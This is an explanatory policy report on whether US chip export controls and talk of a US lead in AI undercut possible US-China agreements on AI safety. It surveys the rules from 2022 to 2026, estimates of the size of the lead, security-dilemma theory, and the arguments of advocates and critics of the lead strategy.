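# Do talk of a US lead and chip export controls undercut US-China agreements on AI?

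## The agreements, the chip controls and the dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), largely to stay ahead in AI. Critics argue that this policy and the accompanying talk of a race deepen Chinese distrust and prevent agreements that both countries may need in order to avoid an AI catastrophe. Supporters argue that a lead gives Washington the bargaining power to get such an agreement, and that control over chips gives it a way to enforce it.

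Many supporters of the controls fear catastrophe as much as the critics do, so the two sides disagree mostly about cause and effect. The dispute also combines positions that a person can hold separately. Someone can want a "democratic lead", in which the United States and its allies stay ahead in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), without adopting "race framing", which describes AI as a contest that one country will win. Someone can also support export controls on chips for military reasons while caring little about a democratic lead or race framing.

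### What the two governments could agree on

"An agreement on AI" might mean anything from a standing meeting to a halt in development. The table lists the agreements by how much they require of each government, from least to most.

| Agreement | What the two governments would do | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks | Officials meet on a schedule and explain their policies and worries | Both sides turning up |
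| Incident warning channel | Each quickly tells the other about a dangerous event, such as an AI-run cyberattack that neither government ordered | Staffed contacts, and some belief that the warnings are honest |
| Joint pledge | Both declare a principle, for example that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons | Political will at the top; nobody checks |
| Shared testing practice | Testers in both countries look for dangerous abilities by common methods and compare results | Technical exchange that gives away no secrets |
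| Verified limits on training | Each caps the size or capability of its training runs and lets the other check | Verification: some way to know where the chips are and what they are running |
| Halt | Both stop building more capable systems, for a set time or until they meet a safety condition | The same verification, plus confidence that neither can gain by a secret restart |

This order reflects difficulty, not usefulness, since a warning channel that works could prevent more harm than a pledge that nobody checks. Distinguishing the kinds of agreement matters because a policy may harm one and leave another untouched. If Beijing cancelled a meeting in response to a new chip rule, regular talks would suffer at once, but a warning channel might survive, since each government gains from hearing about an accident whatever it thinks of the other's trade policy. Similarly, a friendly summit might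 produce a pledge but do nothing for verified limits, if the obstacle to those is the lack of a reliable way to count chips.

### Why governments can control AI chips

Unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and send, chips are physical objects, and very few companies are involved in producing the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and AMD is a distant second. Both are American. A Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, and only Samsung and Intel run factories that are even roughly comparable. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip running, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply almost all of this memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

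All of these firms are based in the United States or in friendly countries and economies. US law reaches many of them directly through the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. A chip that goes from Taiwan to China can therefore still need an American licence. For the rest, Washington depends on its allies. ASML operates under Dutch licensing rules, which cover some of its older machines as well as the newest, and US senators have proposed bills to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

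The chip controls have never cut China off completely. In August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China could still get some advanced chips under licence, some chipmaking equipment, older-generation technology, open-source technology and "third-party computing". The newest rule concerns third-party computing, which means renting computing power on someone else's machines.

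### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips domestically. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as the most expansive export control action in decades and a break in strategy. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had until then followed a sliding scale, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He wanted as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips.

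The Bureau of Industry and Security then spent several years closing gaps in the controls. A revision in October 2023 added a licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies' units outside China. Exporters were still unsure about this requirement in 2026, and on 31 May the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had applied since November 2023 wherever the unit is located. In December 2024 the Bureau added further chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to the controls. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covered the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

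The United States has also loosened its chip controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, American companies can apply to sell China the Nvidia H200, a strong chip from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell line, and other chips of equal or lower performance. The Bureau decides each application on its merits and imposes heavy conditions. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order, a US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

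Anything more powerful faces a "presumption of denial", which means that exporters need a licence and the Bureau expects to refuse it. Press reports reasonably call this a ban. The limit may still change. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), President Trump said in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer ones had replaced them. This looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

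The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), places several limits on renting advanced chips remotely. In advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had held that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully use one remotely in a country such as Malaysia.

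- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, China and Russia among them. What counts is the customer's home and not the data centre's location.
- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.
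- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer falls outside the controls. The aim is to stop companies from countries under restriction from getting AI chips made to order elsewhere.
- The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau never enforced, comes off the books.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit, far fewer than the many thousands of chips in the clusters on which companies train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also covers linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites.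 The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media, because it considers them less of a threat. It will decide licence applications for the data centres case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright.

Accounts differ on when the rule took effect. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press article, that it took effect immediately on 16 November. The Bureau's text ties the effective date to publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, where the rule appeared on 19 November. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures by the time the rule was published.

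Under a recent executive order, US agencies use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what others call "artificial intelligence". In official documents, the term does not indicate how capable a system is.

### How large the US lead is

Estimates of the US lead in AI models come in two forms, which leave very different impressions. One is the number of months Chinese models take to match the abilities of American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model of 2026, was about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to cyber operations, and kept two of them private so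 that no model could have trained on the answers.

The US lead is also expressed as a gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that this gap "has closed almost completely"; Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the Index's figure as 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

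These findings are compatible because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of work. Some popular rankings also rely on users choosing between two answers, and users may reward a pleasing reply as well as a difficult one. The lag in months is more useful for the dispute over agreements, because time is largely what supporters hope to gain from a lead. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but Epoch is not, and its estimate is nearly the same.

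Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on that figure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding (the visible part of websites). CAISI's first evaluation of Kimi K3 was preliminary, and its estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. CAISI (2026) concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another strong Chinese model released that summer, was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release but was still behind the American frontier. By late November, though, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag of up to nine months. Roughly seven or eight months is a fair central estimate, with Chinese models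 level or ahead on particular tasks. This estimate covers only released models, and a laboratory may hold back better ones.

The American lead in compute, the computing power that AI chips supply, is probably much larger, but the measurements are worse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025, but the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. A count by location also misses the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. According to EconoTimes, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100s, the H200's predecessor, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. The Bureau has published no figure of its own. If the estimate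 is roughly right, the November rule affects a large share of the computing power Chinese developers use, and how much of it they lose will depend on how many licences the Bureau grants. Chinese factories also make AI chips, which add to the computing power these developers can use.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

Scholars of international politics have long asked whether pressure of this kind helps or hurts. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict, because each knows its own intentions are defensive, assumes its rival knows this too, and so takes the rival's response as proof of hostility.

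The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of rivalry between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want security. Threats and build-ups confirm the other side's fears, while restraint and reassurance can calm them. The usual example is Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and takes each concession as a sign that its next demand will succeed, so only firmness restrains it. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. The same policy therefore has opposite effects depending on what the rival wants, and the rival's conduct often fits both models. A Chinese drive to build its own chips could be a response to fear or part of a plan for dominance.

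Both ways of thinking appeared in Washington in November 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a deterrence argument in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), welcoming the remote-access rule as a message to the Chinese Communist Party that America was serious. President Trump described a worry closer to the spiral model. Asked about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in a fragile relationship, as Tang reports.

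Jervis later added, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition, because the same processors can serve a hospital, a chatbot or a military hacking unit. A control aimed at the hacking unit therefore also restricts the hospital and the chatbot, and a Chinese official can learn little from the rule itself about how limited the American aim is. The exemption for recommender systems is a small attempt to separate civilian from military uses.

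Part of the case for export controls falls outside both models. Jervis was writing about what each side comes to believe and how it then acts, but a lack of chips slows a Chinese laboratory whatever Beijing concludes about American motives. The controls could therefore both preserve a lead, as supporters hope, and deepen distrust, as critics fear. Their effect on an agreement would then depend on which matters more for that kind of agreement.

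## How advocates of a US lead expect it to produce safety and agreement

Advocates of a US lead expect it to keep the most powerful AI out of authoritarian hands, give developers time to slow down when safety requires it, and get China to agree to terms. A lead could achieve one of these without the others. For example, a country could stay ahead by building at full speed and never slow down or negotiate.

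Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, especially in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made it in a series of essays, starting with *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Anthropic published its own version, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, in May 2026. They all have money at stake. Aschenbrenner has founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do), according to his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the chip controls hold back.

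These authors argue at length that a lead would keep power from Beijing, and more briefly that it would provide more time. They say much less to support the claim that it would produce an agreement.

### Keeping the most powerful AI from authoritarian governments

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to do the work of billions of tireless scientists and fit decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War, which had no great advantage in numbers over Iraq but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as one-sided. If AI systems quickly design better successors, which he calls an intelligence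 explosion, a few months might be enough. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead this large a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, he defined this as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei used a milder phrase in 2024, "robust military superiority", but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

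Both men also fear repression that nobody could undo. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse or rebel. A ruler with AI police and AI censors would not face that risk and might never fall. Amodei applies part of this worry to democracies and to AI companies, including his own, and wants legal limits on both. He still ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest danger, because it combines strong AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state.

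Advocates of a US lead disagree about what keeps the United States ahead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make good enough chips itself within a few years and could build power stations faster than America. He praised the export controls, but he called most urgently for better security at American laboratories, from which he expected China to steal algorithms and finished models. Amodei puts chips first. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got those chips, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared China would then put more of its talent and industry into military uses and pull ahead. If it didn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips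 from China.

Anthropic cites two analyses to support this view. In one, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. In the other, tighter controls leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. If the Huawei figures are even roughly right, Aschenbrenner was too quick to assume that China could make its own chips in large numbers.

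The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so that China has no equal to a new American system until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, but China puts them to use faster, sells them cheaply across the poorer world and hacks more effectively. Anthropic asks US policymakers for three things to bring about the wide lead:

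- Close the gaps in the controls by acting against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and loopholes for chipmaking equipment, and give the enforcers more money.
- Punish "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fake accounts to harvest an American model's answers and train their own models on them.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

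The Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 meets part of the first request. In May, Anthropic had complained that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line, and Anthropic expects the contest for advantage to have no end. It therefore wants democracies to lead without fully framing the contest as a race, although it ends its paper by endorsing people who work to ensure that democracies "are winning in 2028".

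This part of the argument doesn't require an agreement, which helps explain why it appeals to politicians with little interest in AI safety.

### Buying time to slow down

Advocates of a US lead fear that developers will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may have to pause at critical moments. He imagines a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion, or a large shift of compute from making AI more capable to alignment research, the work of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. He argues that nobody would dare do this with a lead of only two months, but that with a two-year lead America could "cash in" part of it to take such steps.

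Amodei has used similar reasoning to reconcile his support for chip controls with his old worry about racing. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the two countries are neck and neck, it is rational for both to keep pushing and nothing holds either back. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he proposes to slow autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then use that time to build AI more carefully. He promises only a "slight moderation" in their pace, because they must still win comfortably. Anthropic's 2028 paper adds that in a close contest, companies would skip pre-release safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate.

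This is the strongest safety argument for the controls. It does not depend on Chinese goodwill, but the size of the lead matters a great deal. If China kept up its pace, a six-month pause would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months and a 12-month lead to six. The present lead is roughly seven or eight months, so the same pause would leave only a month or two. By Aschenbrenner's own standard, the US lead is not yet large enough for such a pause.

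Someone must also choose to use the lead for safety. An American company that is two years ahead of its Chinese competitors but two months ahead of a rival in San Francisco is still in a close race. Amodei therefore wants a legal framework that binds all developers in democratic countries. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside testers examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Amodei conceded in *The Adolescence of Technology* that US policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals, though he has since found them more open.

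President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that fears losing its lead this much is unlikely to give up six months of it voluntarily. Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume that the fear would fade as the lead grew, which is plausible, but neither shows that it would.

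### Bringing China to terms

The texts differ most over when an agreement with China would come, and some leave it out.

| Text | Where an agreement comes in | What China would get | Why China would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Once it is clear that the US will win | Non-interference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits | It knows it has lost |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | After a growing coalition of democracies has isolated its rivals | The benefits of AI, and no fight with a stronger enemy | Holding out costs more than joining |
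| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) | Nowhere | – | – |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | No deal to stop building; an international taboo on AI-powered tyranny | – | – |
| Anthropic's 2028 paper (2026) | Safety dialogue whenever possible, with the best prospects under a large US lead | Not specified | American "leverage" |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) | When a country meets the coalition's standards | Chips, shared economic benefits and mutual defence | Membership becomes too attractive to refuse |

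Aschenbrenner, who gives the fullest reasoning, calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that understands AI well enough to fear an accident will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. He argues that each side could gain a decisive lead by restarting in secret, and would know that the other could too. He contrasts this with the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so no secret programme could have overturned the balance. Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. A deal may suit both sides today, but one of them may later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise that it won't.

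Aschenbrenner proposes that the US make it clear to China that it will lose the race before offering it a deal. The US would then promise to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to sign because it would have no better option, and the US to make the offer because it would rather avoid a desperate attack on its data centres. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, backed by American military power, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology in return for forgoing the bomb.

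The argument is coherent, but it only shifts the commitment problem. On his own account, the winner could destroy China's nuclear deterrent, so Beijing would have to trust an American promise of non-interference that it could not enforce. He does not explain why it would. The offer would also be hard to time. He warns that rivals will have a strong incentive to disable each other's AI clusters before one of them gains a permanent lead. The offer must therefore come late enough for China to be sure of defeat but early enough for it to prefer signing to attacking, and he does not explain how to recognise that moment.

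A deal on this schedule would also do little for safety during the intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner expects the danger to be greatest. Any slowdown in that period would be America's own decision. Verified limits on training would come only after one side had already built the systems they were meant to restrain.

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as the carrot to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. The American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in a somewhat similar way in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain.

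That bargain would require far more than a safety agreement. Rivals must "give up competing with democracies", and under the 2026 version of the plan members must also reject AI-powered repression. Amodei says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but the Communist Party he describes already relies on AI surveillance and could hardly join without changing how it rules. A narrow deal on testing or accidents would not require such a change.

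He named the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won. An exchange in Mark Beall's column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) suggests how this might sound in Beijing. Beall told a counterpart there that Washington and Moscow needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one remark, but it shows how an outcome that American advocates find hopeful can look like a disaster to the people they want to persuade.

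By 2026 Amodei had little hope of an agreement to stop developing AI. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Because there was so much to gain and no way to enforce a deal, he could not see "how we could possibly convince them to stop". His case for a buffer therefore assumes that no such agreement is available. He did call for international norms against the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and propaganda.

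Anthropic is more optimistic about lesser forms of cooperation. It supports safety dialogue with Chinese AI experts, says some risks require the two countries to engage with each other, and thinks the prospects are best when America has a large advantage. In its good scenario for 2028, the United States has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The claim may be true, but Anthropic asserts it without saying what Washington would ask for or offer in return, or why a China that was far behind would cooperate when it could put everything into catching up.

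Bessent made the official version of the claim on 14 May 2026, the day Anthropic published its paper and while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing. He told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead. Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead* (2026) reproduces the remarks. He described a planned protocol on best practices, meant mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

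Bessent was well placed to know what the Chinese had said in private, but he offered no evidence beyond the talks themselves. China might have joined them for other reasons, since it also has cause to fear terrorists with powerful AI. His claim also covers only talks. A US lead that brings officials to a meeting might still not get inspectors into a data centre.

Limited cooperation evidently does not have to wait for US dominance, which counts against one part of the lead strategy. In September 2026, Sedensky reported, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected a new dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts while competition continued. The American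 lead was then well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, and further still from the certain victory after which Aschenbrenner would make his offer. Limits on training might have to wait, because Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating applies to them.

### Jeffrey Ding's critique of Anthropic's paper

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the 2028 paper about two weeks after it appeared, in an issue of his ChinAI newsletter titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions that he considered unfounded, several of them about the urgency of a lead. Ding noted that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now expected it by 2028, and joked that AGI is always two years away. He also disputed the claim that an army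 could field a new AI capability within weeks. He had found in his research that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armed forces. He did not accept that China would make better use of equally good AI, because its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

If Ding is right about slow adoption of AI, a lead of a year or two would not bring a decisive advantage, and Beijing would have less reason to give in. The drawbacks of export controls would also matter more, because China would have time to build a chip industry that US rules could not restrict.

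One reader commented under the post that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of very fast progress, especially from AI that improves itself. The objection has some force against his joke about timing, since models have improved very quickly in 2026, but less against his history of adoption. Ding allowed that self-improving AI might break the pattern, but pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product and the team of three engineers still had to reorganise their work, at one stage spending every Friday cleaning up bad output. As a counterexample, the makers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But fixing a browser is much easier than reorganising an army, so the example does not settle the matter.

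Ding makes his most important point about the prospects of an agreement in a footnote. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors reduces the danger under some conditions. This is weak support, because the model's result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. He then welcomes Anthropic's wish to engage with China but argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls "might be worth" the harm to cooperation, but objects that Anthropic does not acknowledge that harm.

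### Safety advocates who reject the strategy

Many people who fear catastrophe from AI oppose the lead strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (October 2024), published within days of Amodei's essay, the physicist Max Tegmark called the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests. His main reason is that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, it does not matter who builds it first, and "the only winners will be machines". He wants countries to develop "tool AI" instead, meaning systems built for particular purposes that people can keep under control. Tegmark has since described the safety community as increasingly split into two camps, one of which thinks superintelligence is inevitable and so wants its own side to build it first.

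Tegmark and Aschenbrenner disagree largely about whether a US lead would give researchers enough time to solve alignment. A two-year lead helps a great deal if they can solve it in that time, but if the problem takes 20 years, the lead only determines which country loses control of AI.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, replied to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), arguing that cooperation is in the national interest. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues instead that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create a dangerous rivalry while presenting it as one that already exists.

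Other critics want a deal with China before superintelligence exists, whereas Aschenbrenner would have the rules follow victory. Daniel Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI employee, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In his team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment.

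Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with Beijing as part of his legacy as a peacemaker. Beall also wanted a deal in 2026, and thought Trump already had the leverage to get one. People who agree that America's lead is an asset can therefore disagree about when to use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), supports the chip controls Amodei advocates but objects to Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing of the relationship with China.

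## How talk of winning a race affects both governments

Mowshowitz wants chip controls without the adversarial language, which makes sense only if the language itself does harm. Washington has used the language of a race to justify nearly opposite chip policies, so the language can be separated from the controls. Key officials under President Biden worried that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently, and they tried to keep advanced chips from China. The Trump administration also spoke of a race but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

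Critics believe talk of a race makes Beijing suspicious of American safety proposals, weakens the people in China who argue for safety limits, and leaves Washington with less to offer. Each of these claims depends partly on whether China is in the race Americans describe.

### Where the race framing came from

The American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, commentators called the plan a new "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that spurred the American space programme. American companies soon found the rivalry useful. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government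 money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Official bodies then adopted the idea. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and declared in the first sentence that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

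Yi-Ling Liu tells most of this history in the Transformer article, which draws on *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The evidence consists of advertisements, testimony to Congress, company submissions, official reports and the careers of people who moved between think tanks and government. Liu compares what each speaker said about China with what that speaker wanted. For example, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

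This is good evidence about who spread the race framing and what they stood to gain. It cannot show that they were wrong about China, and Liu accepts that some of them sincerely believed the framing. By 2026, companies on opposite sides of a dispute were citing the American lead to support their positions. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter from more than 100 companies that called open-weight models vital to that lead. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning Washington privately that Chinese companies were closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

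### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues against the race framing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all the talk of an AI race for global dominance comes from the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which he calls the race a fiction in its origins and "in significant regards" still one. He does not dismiss superintelligence, and finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He worries that Americans who believe in the race will cut corners on safety and provoke China into joining it.

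Chinese plans and speeches are the main evidence for his view. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reviewed several of them in a 2025 article for The Wire China, and Liu covers the plans up to spring 2026. Xi Jinping's latest remarks appear in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| Date | Document or speech | Content on AI |
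| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| 2024 | Resolution on Reform and Modernization | Overcome technological "chokepoints"; set up an AI security oversight system |
| 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Spread AI through the economy; no mention of AGI or superintelligence |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | A global governance plan that asks for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable |
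| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Shared governance rules and technical standards |
| November 2026 | Xi at his meeting with Trump, Shenzhen | US-China coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

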